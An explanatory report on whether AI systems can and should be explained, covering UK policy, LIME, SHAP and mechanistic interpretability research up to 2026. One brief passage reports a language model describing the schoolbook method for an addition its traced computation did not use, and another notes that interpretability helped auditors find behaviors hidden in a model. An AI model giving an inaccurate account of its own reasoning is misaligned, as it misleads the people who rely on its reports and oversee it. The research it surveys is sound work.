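# The black box argument against explaining AI systems, and whether explanation costs progress

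## What does the black box argument claim?

In AI, a black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see, but they cannot follow how it turns one into the other. Supporters of the black box argument hold that nobody can explain how the most capable AI systems work, and that demanding explanations would slow development. They conclude that people should accept these systems and judge them by their results.

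*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), a report by the UK House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, gives one of the plainest official versions of the argument. The report concluded a nineteen-month inquiry and listed twelve challenges that AI poses for government. On the sixth, the "Black Box Challenge", the MPs advised accepting that the workings of some models "are and will remain unexplainable" and concentrating on checking the outputs. They thought this challenge was perhaps the most far-reaching of the twelve, because most public policy, like the scientific method, depends on people being able to inspect the reasons for a decision. Nine months earlier, in a list carried by Wired-Gov, the committee had described black boxes more neutrally as "a challenge to transparency requirements".

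The detailed recommendations are milder than the headline. In the body of the report, the committee wrote that "total explainability" was impossible, which is a much weaker claim, since hardly anything has a total explanation. It also asked regulators to put testing first and to try to establish how models arrived at their outputs, while accepting that certainty would be hard to achieve. The evidence the committee quoted is also weaker than the headline. An expert paper for the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 had stated that researchers "currently cannot generate human-understandable accounts" of how general-purpose models reach their outputs. That finding describes the state of research in 2024, and the committee itself added the words "will remain".

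In the press release *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, Greg Clark, the committee's chair, gave a practical reason for the advice. Biases may not be detectable in how a model is built, he argued, so somebody has to look for them in its output. But the committee also wanted trained people to review and verify automated decisions in areas such as insurance and recruitment, and those affected to have a right to challenge them. It is hard to see how a reviewer could do that job well without any account of why the system decided as it did.

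A general election followed within weeks, so a new government wrote the reply, published on 10 January 2025 as the committee's special report *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025). As Tom Whittaker of the law firm Burges Salmon summarized it in *Governance of AI*, ministers promised legislation for the developers of the most powerful models and left most other uses of AI to existing regulators. On the committee's specific challenges, including explainability, they pointed to work already in progress, such as a public register of AI systems used by public bodies. People can learn from a register that a system is in use, but not why it gave an answer. According to Wiggin's *Governance of AI*, ministers also undertook to give the AI Safety Institute, the government's body for testing advanced models, a statutory basis. The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, came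 up again in February 2026, when the AI minister Kanishka Narayan gave evidence to the inquiry behind the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Whatever ministers may think about the limits of explanation, British policy has put much of its effort into testing.

### Why a trained network is hard to read

Early AI programs did not raise this problem. Specialists wrote the rules of an "expert system" by hand (if these symptoms, then this diagnosis), and the program explained a conclusion by displaying the rules that had led to it. *Scope and Sense of Explainability for AI-Systems* (Leventi-Peetz, Östreich and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and a private company, describes how machine learning changed this. Programmers used to supply rules and inputs to get results, but now they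 supply inputs and results, and a training procedure derives the rules. This is far easier for many problems. Nobody can write down rules for spotting a tumor in a scan, for example, but hospitals can collect thousands of scans with the diagnosis attached.

The most capable systems today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Each unit in a network takes in some numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products together with a constant $b$, and applies a fixed function $f$:

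$$h = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b).$$

The result $h$ goes on to the next layer of units, and so on until the last layer gives the output. No programmer chooses the weights. Training usually starts from random values. The developers feed in an example, compute a number $L$ that measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

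$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. Then they repeat this an enormous number of times. A chatbot's language model, for instance, gets most of its weights from practice at predicting the next piece of a text.

Anyone who has the weights can check every multiplication, but that doesn't show what the weights mean. When a bank scores loan applicants by hand and takes off 20 points for a missed payment, the 20 is a reason because it belongs to a named fact and has the same effect on every applicant's score. A typical weight in a network connects one unnamed intermediate quantity to another, and its effect on the answer depends on many other weights. Leventi-Peetz and colleagues had millions of such numbers in mind when they called the internal processes of a trained network untraceable, and large language models have since reached hundreds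 of billions. Training from a different random start, or on the same examples in a different order, can also produce a network with different weights and similar accuracy, so it would be odd to call any one set of weights *the* reasons for a decision.

The black box argument concerns this kind of opacity, which comes from complexity and is easy to confuse with secrecy. A company may refuse to disclose even a simple scoring formula, and a court or regulator can end that secrecy by ordering disclosure. Disclosure does not solve the problem of complexity. Meta lets people download the weights of its Llama 3 language models, but the weights are a very large file of numbers, and having them does not bring a person much nearer to knowing why the model gave a particular answer. The argument does not apply when a firm says that nobody can explain its system but means that it would rather not show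 how the system works.

In this report, an explanation is an account of why a system gave an output, or of how it works, that a particular person can use for a particular purpose. A borrower who was refused a loan needs to know what to change, while an engineer looking for a fault needs a quite different explanation. There are several ways to produce an explanation, and the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Interpretable machine learning* (2020) had already briefed Parliament on some of them.

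One way is to build an interpretable model, meaning one whose calculation a person can follow directly without a separate explanation, such as the bank's points system or a short decision tree.

Another approach is to leave the black box as it is and apply a separate method after training, which gives a post-hoc explanation. For images, this is often a heat map of the regions that counted most toward the answer. Leventi-Peetz and colleagues recall a well-known case in which a classifier mistook a husky for a wolf because there was snow in the picture. A heat map highlighting the snow would expose that mistake.

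Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have the more ambitious goal of reverse-engineering the computations inside a trained network.

These differences matter for the argument, because an objection to one kind of explanation often leaves the others untouched.

### The argument in four steps

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Nobody can explain the most capable AI models.
2. A requirement to explain would mean weaker models or slower development.
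3. That loss outweighs what people would gain from the explanations.
4. So people should accept the models unexplained and test their outputs.

The argument is strongest when lives depend on performance. Suppose, with invented figures, that a black box finds 95 of every 100 tumors in a set of scans and that the best interpretable model finds 90. A hospital that uses the interpretable model will miss five more tumors in every hundred. It gives up that performance to reach a stated level of explanation, which in other cases may require more computing or labor instead. A defender of the black box can fairly ask what the five patients gained, since they would presumably have preferred a correct diagnosis without reasons to a missed tumor with a clear account of how the model missed it.

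A person can accept some of the four steps and reject others, though people often treat them as inseparable. A judge might agree that nobody can explain a program that predicts reoffending, and for that reason refuse to let it influence a sentence. Or engineers might be able to explain a model's answer, but only after months of work on that one answer. Then step 1 is false, but explanation still takes a great deal of work. Conversely, if a points system predicts loan defaults as well as a neural network that nobody can explain, a bank loses no accuracy by using the points system.

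Babic and Cohen (2023), in *Algorithmic Explainability*, show that the second step does not by itself imply the fourth. They grant that choosing interpretable AI may mean choosing less accurate AI, and they advise facing that trade-off openly. Someone who does so may still accept the lower accuracy. They direct their criticism at post-hoc explanations, which they call "fool's gold".

The conclusion also assumes that testing can take the place of explanation, which could be false even if the first three steps were all true. *When black box algorithms are (not) appropriate* (2020) calls judging an algorithm by its results alone "outcome reasoning" and argues that a large class of prediction problems is unsuitable for it. One of its examples is the standard research contest in which teams compete for the best score on a shared dataset. According to the paper, winning such a contest gives no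 basis for using the algorithm in the real world.

### Who has defended which step

The best-known statements of the argument date from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT, and their examples are loan decisions, medical images and the board game Go. This does not make them wrong, but any claims in them about what is impossible are about the methods of those years.

Leventi-Peetz and colleagues come closest to defending the whole chain. On the first step, they report that explaining how a deep-learning system functions under an arbitrary input is "considered to be generally impossible". They cite the number of weights and the fact that some systems keep learning in use, so an explanation may be out of date by the time somebody reads it. They also compare networks to chaotic systems, in which a tiny change at the start makes a large difference later. In a famous demonstration, a network classified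 a picture as a panda with 57.7 percent confidence, then as a gibbon with 99 percent confidence after researchers added a small perturbation. They also complain that heat maps are often ambiguous and not repeatable. These difficulties are real, but explaining what a system would do with *any* input is a far bigger job than explaining why it turned down one loan, and the problems with heat maps are evidence only against that method.

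David Weinberger, a technology writer long connected with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, has a more philosophical reason for the first step. In *Don't Make AI Artificially Stupid in the Name of Transparency* and a longer essay, both from 2018, he argued that people build models with few enough variables for a human mind to grasp, but machine learning can produce models that work and yet, in a passage Quartz quoted, "cannot be reduced enough for humans to understand or to explain them". In his view, this complexity is the reason for using them, so simplifying them removes what made them accurate, which gives him the second step as well. Quartz grouped Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, with him.

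Five years later, Weinberger had softened his position. *A Plea for Inexplicability* (2023) still traced the opacity of models to the world itself, arguing that a model can be complex because its data are complex, and the data because the world is. Nobody can fully explain why exactly these people stood at a crossing this morning, and a model may find useful patterns in such events without anyone being able to state them. But Weinberger now said explicitly that he did not oppose work on interpretability, which he called a potentially powerful weapon against bias, and he allowed that something may be inexplicable only because nobody has found the explanation yet. This concession matters because, from the outside, a model made complex by its subject looks just like one that is complex because nobody tried a simpler one. Advait Sarkar of Microsoft Research has taken a similar line on the first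 and last steps. He argues that explanation may never catch up with the growing complexity of models, but that this is less of a problem than it seems because a model can be useful even when the explanation of it is wrong.

Leventi-Peetz and colleagues offer some engineering evidence that explanation reduces performance. Developers have trained a second, "explainability" network alongside the one that performs the task. In some cases the task network classified better than the explainability network, and the extra computing made the method impractical for dense networks or large numbers of features. Their more memorable example comes from the 2016 Go match between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game baffled expert commentators, who later came to admire it. Leventi-Peetz and colleagues ask how anyone could have convinced a person in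 advance that this was the right move. They argue that people who reject every solution they don't thoroughly understand will reject brilliant ones as well.

This is a good argument against a human veto on surprising decisions, but much weaker evidence that explanation is impossible, because Go players did come to see the point of the move afterward. Go is also an unusually favorable setting for a black box, since the rules are fixed, a bad move can lose only a game, and everybody knows who won at the end. These conditions don't hold for a doctor who follows a baffling recommendation.

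The third step is a value judgment, which Elizabeth Holm, a materials scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, treated most carefully in 2019. She had informally asked colleagues why they avoided deep learning, and most answered that they did not know how to interpret the results. Holm thought a blanket refusal too hasty and described three situations in which using a black box is justified. Sometimes a wrong answer does little harm compared with the value of a right one. In her own field, software labels pixels in images of a material's internal structure, and a few disputed pixels matter less than the weeks of work it saves a graduate student. Sometimes the black box gives the best results available, as when software helps radiologists find cancers and a doctor checks the answer. And sometimes it prompts a new question. A network trained on photographs of the retina could distinguish men's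 eyes from women's by a difference that no specialist had noticed, and researchers then set out to find what it was.

Holm's defense of the third and fourth steps depends on a user who can calculate the consequences of error and say unambiguously what the best result would be. She warned that biased or brittle systems can prevent the user from doing either. She also held that a black box cannot supply causes or understanding, so an engineer who wants to know why a bridge fell down needs something else.

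Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, argued for testing AI systems in a June 2017 talk in Sydney, as reported in TechCentral.ie's *Google's research chief questions value of explainable AI* (2017). A machine's explanation, like a person's, may be made up after the decision. Suppose a lender rejects an applicant, citing too little collateral. The real reason may be the collateral or the applicant's skin color, and the applicant cannot tell which from the explanation. An examiner can find any such bias by looking at the lender's decisions across a wide variety of cases. With a machine, the examiner can also change one detail of an application and see whether the decision changes.

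Norvig called explanations good to have but wanted other checks as well. In that talk he supported the testing half of the fourth step and lowered the value that the third step puts on explanations, but he did not address whether explaining a model makes it worse. His doubt also applies mainly to post-hoc explanations, in which one system produces the answer and another produces the reasons. With the bank's points system, the stated reason is the real one, provided that the bank really uses the system.

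David Ferrucci, who had led the IBM project that built Watson, the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, took the opposite side in Axios' *The battle behind making machines more human-like*. "I need an explanation," he said. "I wanted to be able to critique it." He was concerned about responsibility. A person who acts on a computer's advice has to answer for the result, and Ferrucci did not want to gamble on advice whose rationale he could not examine. A good test record does not fully meet this objection, because it shows how often the system is right but not whether it is right this time.

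Leventi-Peetz and colleagues wondered whether a guarantee of very low error could one day replace the demand for explanations. Such a guarantee would answer much of Ferrucci's worry. But they concede that nobody can safely quantify how well these systems predict under real-world conditions. The panda image that was misclassified as a gibbon shows why, since a network can classify one picture correctly and fail on another that looks the same to a person.

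## Can the most capable models be explained at all?

Many people who build AI models would accept the first step of the black box argument, at least as a description of the present. In late 2025 the front page of Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the company publishes its research on the inside of language models, stated that "nobody really knows how they work internally". But the advice to stop asking for explanations makes sense only if they will never come, or will come too late to be useful. If researchers merely haven't found them yet, a government can wait for them or pay for them.

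### The case for impossibility

Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to prove two limits on explaining AI systems. *Unexplainability* means that, for certain decisions of an intelligent system, nobody can give an explanation that is both 100 percent accurate and comprehensible. *Incomprehensibility* means that no human can completely understand a 100 percent accurate explanation of certain decisions. Both claims are limited to certain decisions. Yampolskiy was thinking mainly of a superintelligent system working on novel problems, and he granted that a tic-tac-toe program is easy to explain.

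His everyday example is a mortgage lender whose neural network uses a hundred facts about each applicant. The lender can report all hundred facts and every weight, which is accurate but useless to the applicant. Or it can name the one or two facts that counted most, which the applicant can understand. But the other 98 facts contributed too, and a model that used only the top two might have produced a different decision.

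Yampolskiy generalized this with an argument from data compression. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the model, because otherwise it is just a copy, and by his definition it must keep everything relevant to the decision. So it has to work like a zip file, which is smaller than the original but loses nothing. No program can shrink every file this way, because there are fewer short files than long ones. Some long files would have to share the same shorter version, and nobody could tell which original to restore.

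A small case shows how severe the limit is. Take a model that answers yes or no on the basis of ten yes/no facts. There are $2^{10} = 1024$ combinations of facts, and the answer to each can be yes or no, so there are $2^{1024}$ different functions that the model might compute. Now count the explanations. If people write them in binary and allow up to 100 bits, about a dozen characters of ordinary text, the number available is

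$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{100} = 2^{101} - 1.$$

Even if every one of these strings described a different function exactly, they would cover less than $2^{101}/2^{1024} = 2^{-923}$ of the functions, or fewer than one in $10^{277}$. Allowing longer explanations barely helps, because covering even half of the functions requires some explanations of at least 1,023 bits, and the complete table of answers takes only 1,024.

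The arithmetic is correct, but it concerns functions picked at random, and deployed models don't compute such functions. "Approve anyone with at least six yeses" is one of the $2^{1024}$ functions, and it fits on one line. Suppose somebody fills in the table by tossing a coin 1,024 times and then trains a network on 900 of the rows. The network might memorize all 900, but it would do no better than chance on the other 124, because the tosses are independent. So when a model predicts well on cases outside its training data, it must have picked up some regularity, and regularity allows a description to be shorter than the table.

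A network's weights describe its behavior in far less space than a full table of its answers would, but they are still far too long for anyone to read. A network that sorts black-and-white images of 32 by 32 pixels has $2^{1024}$ possible inputs, and a full table would need an entry for each. A million weights of 16 bits each describe the same function in 16 million bits. Whether somebody can compress that further, to a length a person could read, depends on the particular network. Weinberger may be right that some models are complex because the world is, but the counting argument can't show that.

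Most people who want an explanation are also asking a narrower question than the one in Yampolskiy's definition. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an applicant rejected by a bank's system who learns that it would have accepted them if their income had been 200 dollars higher, with no other change. This explanation leaves out nearly all of the model, but it can be exactly true, and the bank can check it by rerunning the application with the higher income.

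The claim of incomprehensibility is harder to dismiss. A chess program can justify a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in twelve moves, and a patient player can check those moves. But a justification can be any length, and Yampolskiy points out that a programmer could rewrite a neural network as a gigantic tree of "if" statements without making it any easier to understand. People hold about seven items in short-term memory, and he thinks some concepts are beyond even the smartest of them. His appeal to Gödel's incompleteness theorem adds much less. The theorem implies that some true statements of arithmetic have no proof within a given formal system, but each output of a network comes from a finite calculation, which a computer can repeat and check step by step. The obstacle is the length of the calculation, which Gödel's theorem doesn't address.

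In any case, Yampolskiy's work is awkward support for the black box argument, because he draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He agrees that a system restricted to explainable decisions would sometimes have to pass over the best one, which is a version of step 2. But he thinks engineers need accurate explanations to find out why a system failed. He also warns that people who get used to accepting answers as if from an oracle would not notice when the answers became wrong or manipulative.

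### Opaque to whom?

In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Carlos Zednik (2019) argues that a system can be opaque only relative to a particular person. He starts from the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements that matter for explaining it. Zednik adds that different people need to know different elements because they ask different questions.

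A program that estimates the risk of lending to an applicant can be clear to the bank teller who uses it and still baffle its developer and a regulator, because each needs to know something different about it. The teller needs to know what to enter for income, date of birth and address, and which output to pass on to the back office. If the program starts to rate too many reliable borrowers as risky, the developer needs to find the weights, or the patterns that many weights encode together, that are pushing the scores up. The regulator needs to know whether the program complies with the law against discrimination, including, for instance, whether it uses address as a stand-in for ethnicity.

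Zednik remarks that developers usually have the weights already and are often the first to call for more explanation. A higher-level account of what the network has learned to detect may help them more, just as a psychologist can explain a person's behavior through beliefs and desires without listing neurons. Zednik considers the different kinds of account equally legitimate, though not equally useful to everyone.

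A defender of the black box argument can fairly reply that people have a harder question than the teller's about the most capable models. They want to know what a model will do in situations nobody has tried, which is closer to the developer's question and often harder. Zednik's point still matters, because the MPs' term "unexplainable" doesn't specify who is asking or what they want to know, and courts, patients and borrowers mostly make narrow demands.

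Humphreys used the term *essential* opacity for cases in which a person cannot come to know the relevant elements, but Zednik notes that this "cannot" is practical. It depends on the person's time, money and computing power, so better tools can make some opaque systems transparent, though perhaps not all. Eric Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, makes the time limit part of the definition, so that a process is opaque if the person responsible for a decision cannot survey its steps in time. An explanation that takes a laboratory six months cannot help a doctor who has to treat a patient today, though an inquiry into the patient's death could still use it.

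### Explaining a model from the outside

Post-hoc methods avoid the problem of a network's size because they don't try to describe the network. One of the best known is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016. "Local" means it explains one output at a time, and "model-agnostic" means it needs only the black box's inputs and outputs. For a rejected loan application $x$, it works roughly as follows.

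1. The program makes thousands of altered copies of the application, changing the income in one, the number of missed payments in another, and so on.
2. It runs the black box $f$ on every copy $z$ and records the score $f(z)$.
3. It gives each copy a weight $\pi_x(z)$, which is large if the copy is close to the real application and small if it is not.
4. It fits a simple model $g$, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to the black box's scores. It chooses the $g$ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

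$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g),$$

where $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity.

5. It reports the features with the largest effects in $g$ as the reasons for the decision.

Suppose the black box computes risk as the square of an applicant's debt, $f(d) = d^2$, with the debt in thousands of dollars. For an applicant who owes \$3,000, LIME would find something close to the straight line $g(d) = 6d - 9$. The line is accurate for similar debts. At \$3,100 it gives 9.6 and the black box gives 9.61. At \$10,000, however, the line gives 51 and the black box gives 100. The explanation "each extra thousand adds about six points" is therefore good advice for this applicant, but it is false as a description of the whole model.

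The wolf and husky case comes from the original LIME paper. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it, then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, eight of them correct. Ten students said they trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students had seen LIME's explanations, only three still trusted it and 25 mentioned snow, so they could find the fault without understanding the network's weights.

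Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known objection. She argued in 2019 that an explanation completely faithful to what the model computes "would equal the original model", and nobody would need the original. So a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. The creators of LIME had already conceded that complete faithfulness is often impossible without a complete description of the model, a remark Rémy Demichelis quotes in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2024). Demichelis compares the demand for complete faithfulness to a Jorge Luis Borges story in which cartographers draw a map as large as the empire, and later generations find it useless. He concludes that full transparency is unattainable and that people should settle for partial interpretations.

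Rudin's argument is sound for an account of the whole model, but it does not count against a true statement about one decision, such as the one about the extra 200 dollars. Nor does it support the black box argument, since Rudin concluded that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. It is still a reason to ask what an inexact explanation leaves out. Demichelis also recalls a legend about Alfred Korzybski, who coined the phrase "the map is not the territory". In the legend, soldiers under his command died in the First World War because their map did not show a machine gun.

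Martens and colleagues describe several ways this can happen with a loan. An explanation may cite "employment stability" when the model does not use it. Or a bank may tell a rejected woman that she needed more income and a smaller loan, but not that the system would have accepted her as a man. Explanations can also be unstable. SHAP, another common method, credits each feature with its average effect across combinations of the other features. A hundred features have $2^{100}$ combinations, so programs often sample them at random. Martens and colleagues point out that two runs with different random seeds can give different lists of "important" features for the same decision.

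*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) accepts that these explanations only approximate a model's reasoning but argues that they are still worth having. Its best evidence is a 2024 experiment by Julian Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists used AI to help them look for lesions in chest X-rays. They were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they saw a map of the regions behind the AI's answer as well as the answer itself than when they saw the answer alone. People who were given explanations were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. In another experiment, by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when the input changed, which is a reasonable test of whether they had learned something about the model.

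Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge the evidence against their position. One study found that explanation methods produced reassuring pictures even for untrained networks, and another found that empty "explanations" raised people's trust about as much as real ones. In some experiments, explanations made people defer more to the machine, or made person and machine perform worse together. Hatherley and colleagues reply partly that human experts explain themselves no better. A consultant's stated reasons often fail to match the process that produced the diagnosis, but colleagues still rely on those reasons.

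The comparison with experts is true but not very reassuring, since the same observation led Norvig to distrust explanations. It also fails when someone has to act on the reason. Hatherley and colleagues mention a manager who blames the budget for rejecting a proposal but really fears for his own role. The budget may justify the rejection, but finding more money won't change his mind. A borrower given a false reason is in the same position as the person who made the proposal. The experiments suggest judging an explanation by whether people who have it make better predictions and decisions than people who don't, which is a more useful standard than faithfulness to the whole model. Some post-hoc explanations meet this standard, but a buyer has to test them to find out which.

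### Reading the network itself

Mechanistic interpretability studies the network's own calculation instead of fitting a second model to its outputs, so Rudin's problem does not arise in the same form. One of the simplest tools is a probe. Researchers record the network's activations, the numbers its units produce as it works, and check whether a weighted sum of them recovers a given quantity. If it does, the network holds that quantity in an easily readable form.

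Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026), in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, probed TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. They gave it tables in which the last column followed the rule $z = a \cdot b + c$. Nobody had programmed the network to multiply before adding, but a probe could read the product $a \cdot b$ in the middle layers, and the signal faded toward the final layers. Gupta and colleagues take this as evidence that the network follows the order of operations. That is plausible, though in their experiments a probe could already read the final answer at layer 5, and the probe for the product improved sharply only at layer 6. Equally important, when they fitted TabPFN separately to many tables with different coefficients, no single probe could read the coefficients across all of them. Each fit seemed to encode them in its own way.

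A probe shows only that information is present. To find out whether a network uses it, researchers have to change the activations and watch the output. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this with a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Given a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model correctly answered "Austin". The researchers traced a path from activity associated with Dallas to activity associated with Texas, and from there to Austin, which was evidence that the model hadn't simply memorized the answer. When they replaced the Texas activity with the corresponding activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is an explanation in a strong sense, because it correctly predicted the effect of an intervention.

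The same researchers traced how the model added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. But when they asked the model how it had added the numbers, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. This was a clear case of what Norvig had suspected, that machines would make up their explanations afterward. The researchers could recognize it only because they had also traced the computation.

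The method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts that the researchers tried, and even a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human work. It also relied on a substitute for part of the network. Researchers had built such substitutes because the network's own units, or neurons, seemed too muddled to interpret. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was "superposition", the idea that a network with too few neurons for its concepts packs unrelated ones into the same neuron. A common remedy was to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts.

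In 2026 several groups found that sparse autoencoders may often be unnecessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues showed that a language model's neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features from sparse autoencoders, and they traced computations directly from neuron to neuron. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped create the original evidence for superposition and now believes he and his colleagues misread it. For instance, the neuron for cats and cars was apparently responding to a V shape that both share.

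An automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found about 1.7 percent of a model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he now estimates that roughly 90 percent of neurons have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. He thinks many neurons that look muddled have branched out during training. For example, one that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how much weak activity is included and on what counts as a single thing, and he calls the whole essay a working hypothesis.

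In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in a fellowship program at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what makes it active. In Llama 3.1, one neuron is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of a Gospel. It promotes the word "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for Saint John. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that facts are spread over many neurons, so making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them, but the neurons involved generally represent related concepts.

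These results seriously weaken the idea that the insides of a language model are unreadable in principle, but they do not yet explain what a model does. Explaining that also requires knowing how the parts combine and how many of them one has to follow. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's companion paper by Curt Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), found neurons to be sparse, easy to describe concisely and predictable in their behavior. In the model tested for sparsity, keeping the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the selected parts of each layer and switching off the rest made the model's prediction error only 2.9 percent worse.

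That is a small share, but 320 neurons in every layer for every word or piece of a word is a lot for a person to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous study (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the same 2.9 percent limit to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the number needed for each piece of text rose about twentyfold, because the largest model has so many more neurons. Larger models may therefore need longer explanations even if their parts are tidier.

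Some specialists think the optimism goes far beyond the evidence. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 percent can both be roughly right, since Hilton's is about whole mechanisms and Cammarata's is about single neurons. But there is no agreed unit for counting "inner workings", so 0.01 percent is better taken as an expert's judgment of how much remains than as a measurement. Another limitation is that these neuron studies used open models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the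 pseudonymous writer testingthewaters finds it reasonable to expect that some of the work will carry over to the leading companies' private models, but notes that outsiders cannot know.

Partial understanding can still be useful. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith, Nanda and colleagues said they would work directly on practical safety problems and measure their progress by experiment. The neuron research now has some practical results of this kind. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text, generally with better results than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviors that researchers had hidden in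 a model. And they helped show that most of the methods tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge seem to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A test of the model's answers could easily miss this, because the answers may be the same in either case.

Developers can also train models to be easier to interpret, or inspect the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. As of the end of 2026, though, researchers can explain many parts of finished networks and some short computations, but not most of what a leading model does.

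### When the model knows more than people do

The most capable models could still become harder to explain. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and the computer scientist Robert West have warned of a "narrowing window to understand AI", as Udinmwen reported in *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* (2026). One of their reasons is that AI systems increasingly design and refine other AI systems. People have never chosen a network's weights, but until recently they chose its architecture, training data and objective, and could say why. If AI systems take over those choices, people will know less about why a network was built the way it was.

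Automation can also help explain models. Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons and tested whether the descriptions predicted when the neurons would be active. Cammarata wants to run such experiments on a much larger scale. If agents can do this reliably, the hours people spend tracing each computation would matter much less. A person would still have to understand the result, however, and Yampolskiy claims that some of what a superhuman system knows is beyond human comprehension.

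Chess is a good place to test this, since programs have been far stronger than any human player for years. Lisa Schut and colleagues did so with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned the game by playing against itself, in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They looked for concepts in the form of directions in the network's activations. Given a position, AlphaZero prefers some continuations and rejects others. The researchers searched for a vector $v$ that gave a higher score to the activations $z^+$ along a preferred line than to the activations $z^-$ along a rejected one:

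$$v \cdot z^{+} \ge v \cdot z^{-}.$$

Many such directions could be meaningless or already familiar to chess players, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. They tested whether a concept was teachable by training a weaker version of the network on example positions, and kept the concept only if the weaker network then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. They tested whether it was new by comparing it with patterns from human games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's own games accounted for it better.

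Then they recruited four top grandmasters. Each first tried to find the best move in a set of positions that illustrated the surviving concepts. The grandmasters then studied AlphaZero's choices for those positions, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four agreed with AlphaZero's choices more often in the final round than in the first, although some improved much more than others.

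The study had only four grandmasters and no comparison group who practiced without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or luck. The grandmasters also learned from examples rather than a stated rule. Still, the researchers extracted concepts from a superhuman network that were apparently new to the best human players, and the players could use them. Yampolskiy could reply that he claimed only that certain decisions are beyond human understanding. The study does not rule this out, because the researchers discarded the concepts that their student network failed to learn and showed the grandmasters only the rest.

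## Do models that people can follow predict worse?

A person can follow an interpretable model's calculation without having to reverse-engineer it. Defenders of the black box argument answer that such models make more mistakes. This is easier to check than claims about what people can understand, because researchers can run two models on the same data and count the errors. They have done so for decades, mostly on tabular data, meaning rows and columns in which each column has a meaning of its own, such as age or income.

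### From Breiman's dilemma to DARPA's chart

The statistician Leo Breiman gave the claim its classic form in *Statistical Modeling* (2001). He complained that most statisticians assumed a simple formula for how nature had produced their data and rarely measured how well it predicted. He wanted them to use whatever method predicted best on data held back from training. This led to what he called the Occam dilemma, after the principle that simpler theories are better: "Simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors."

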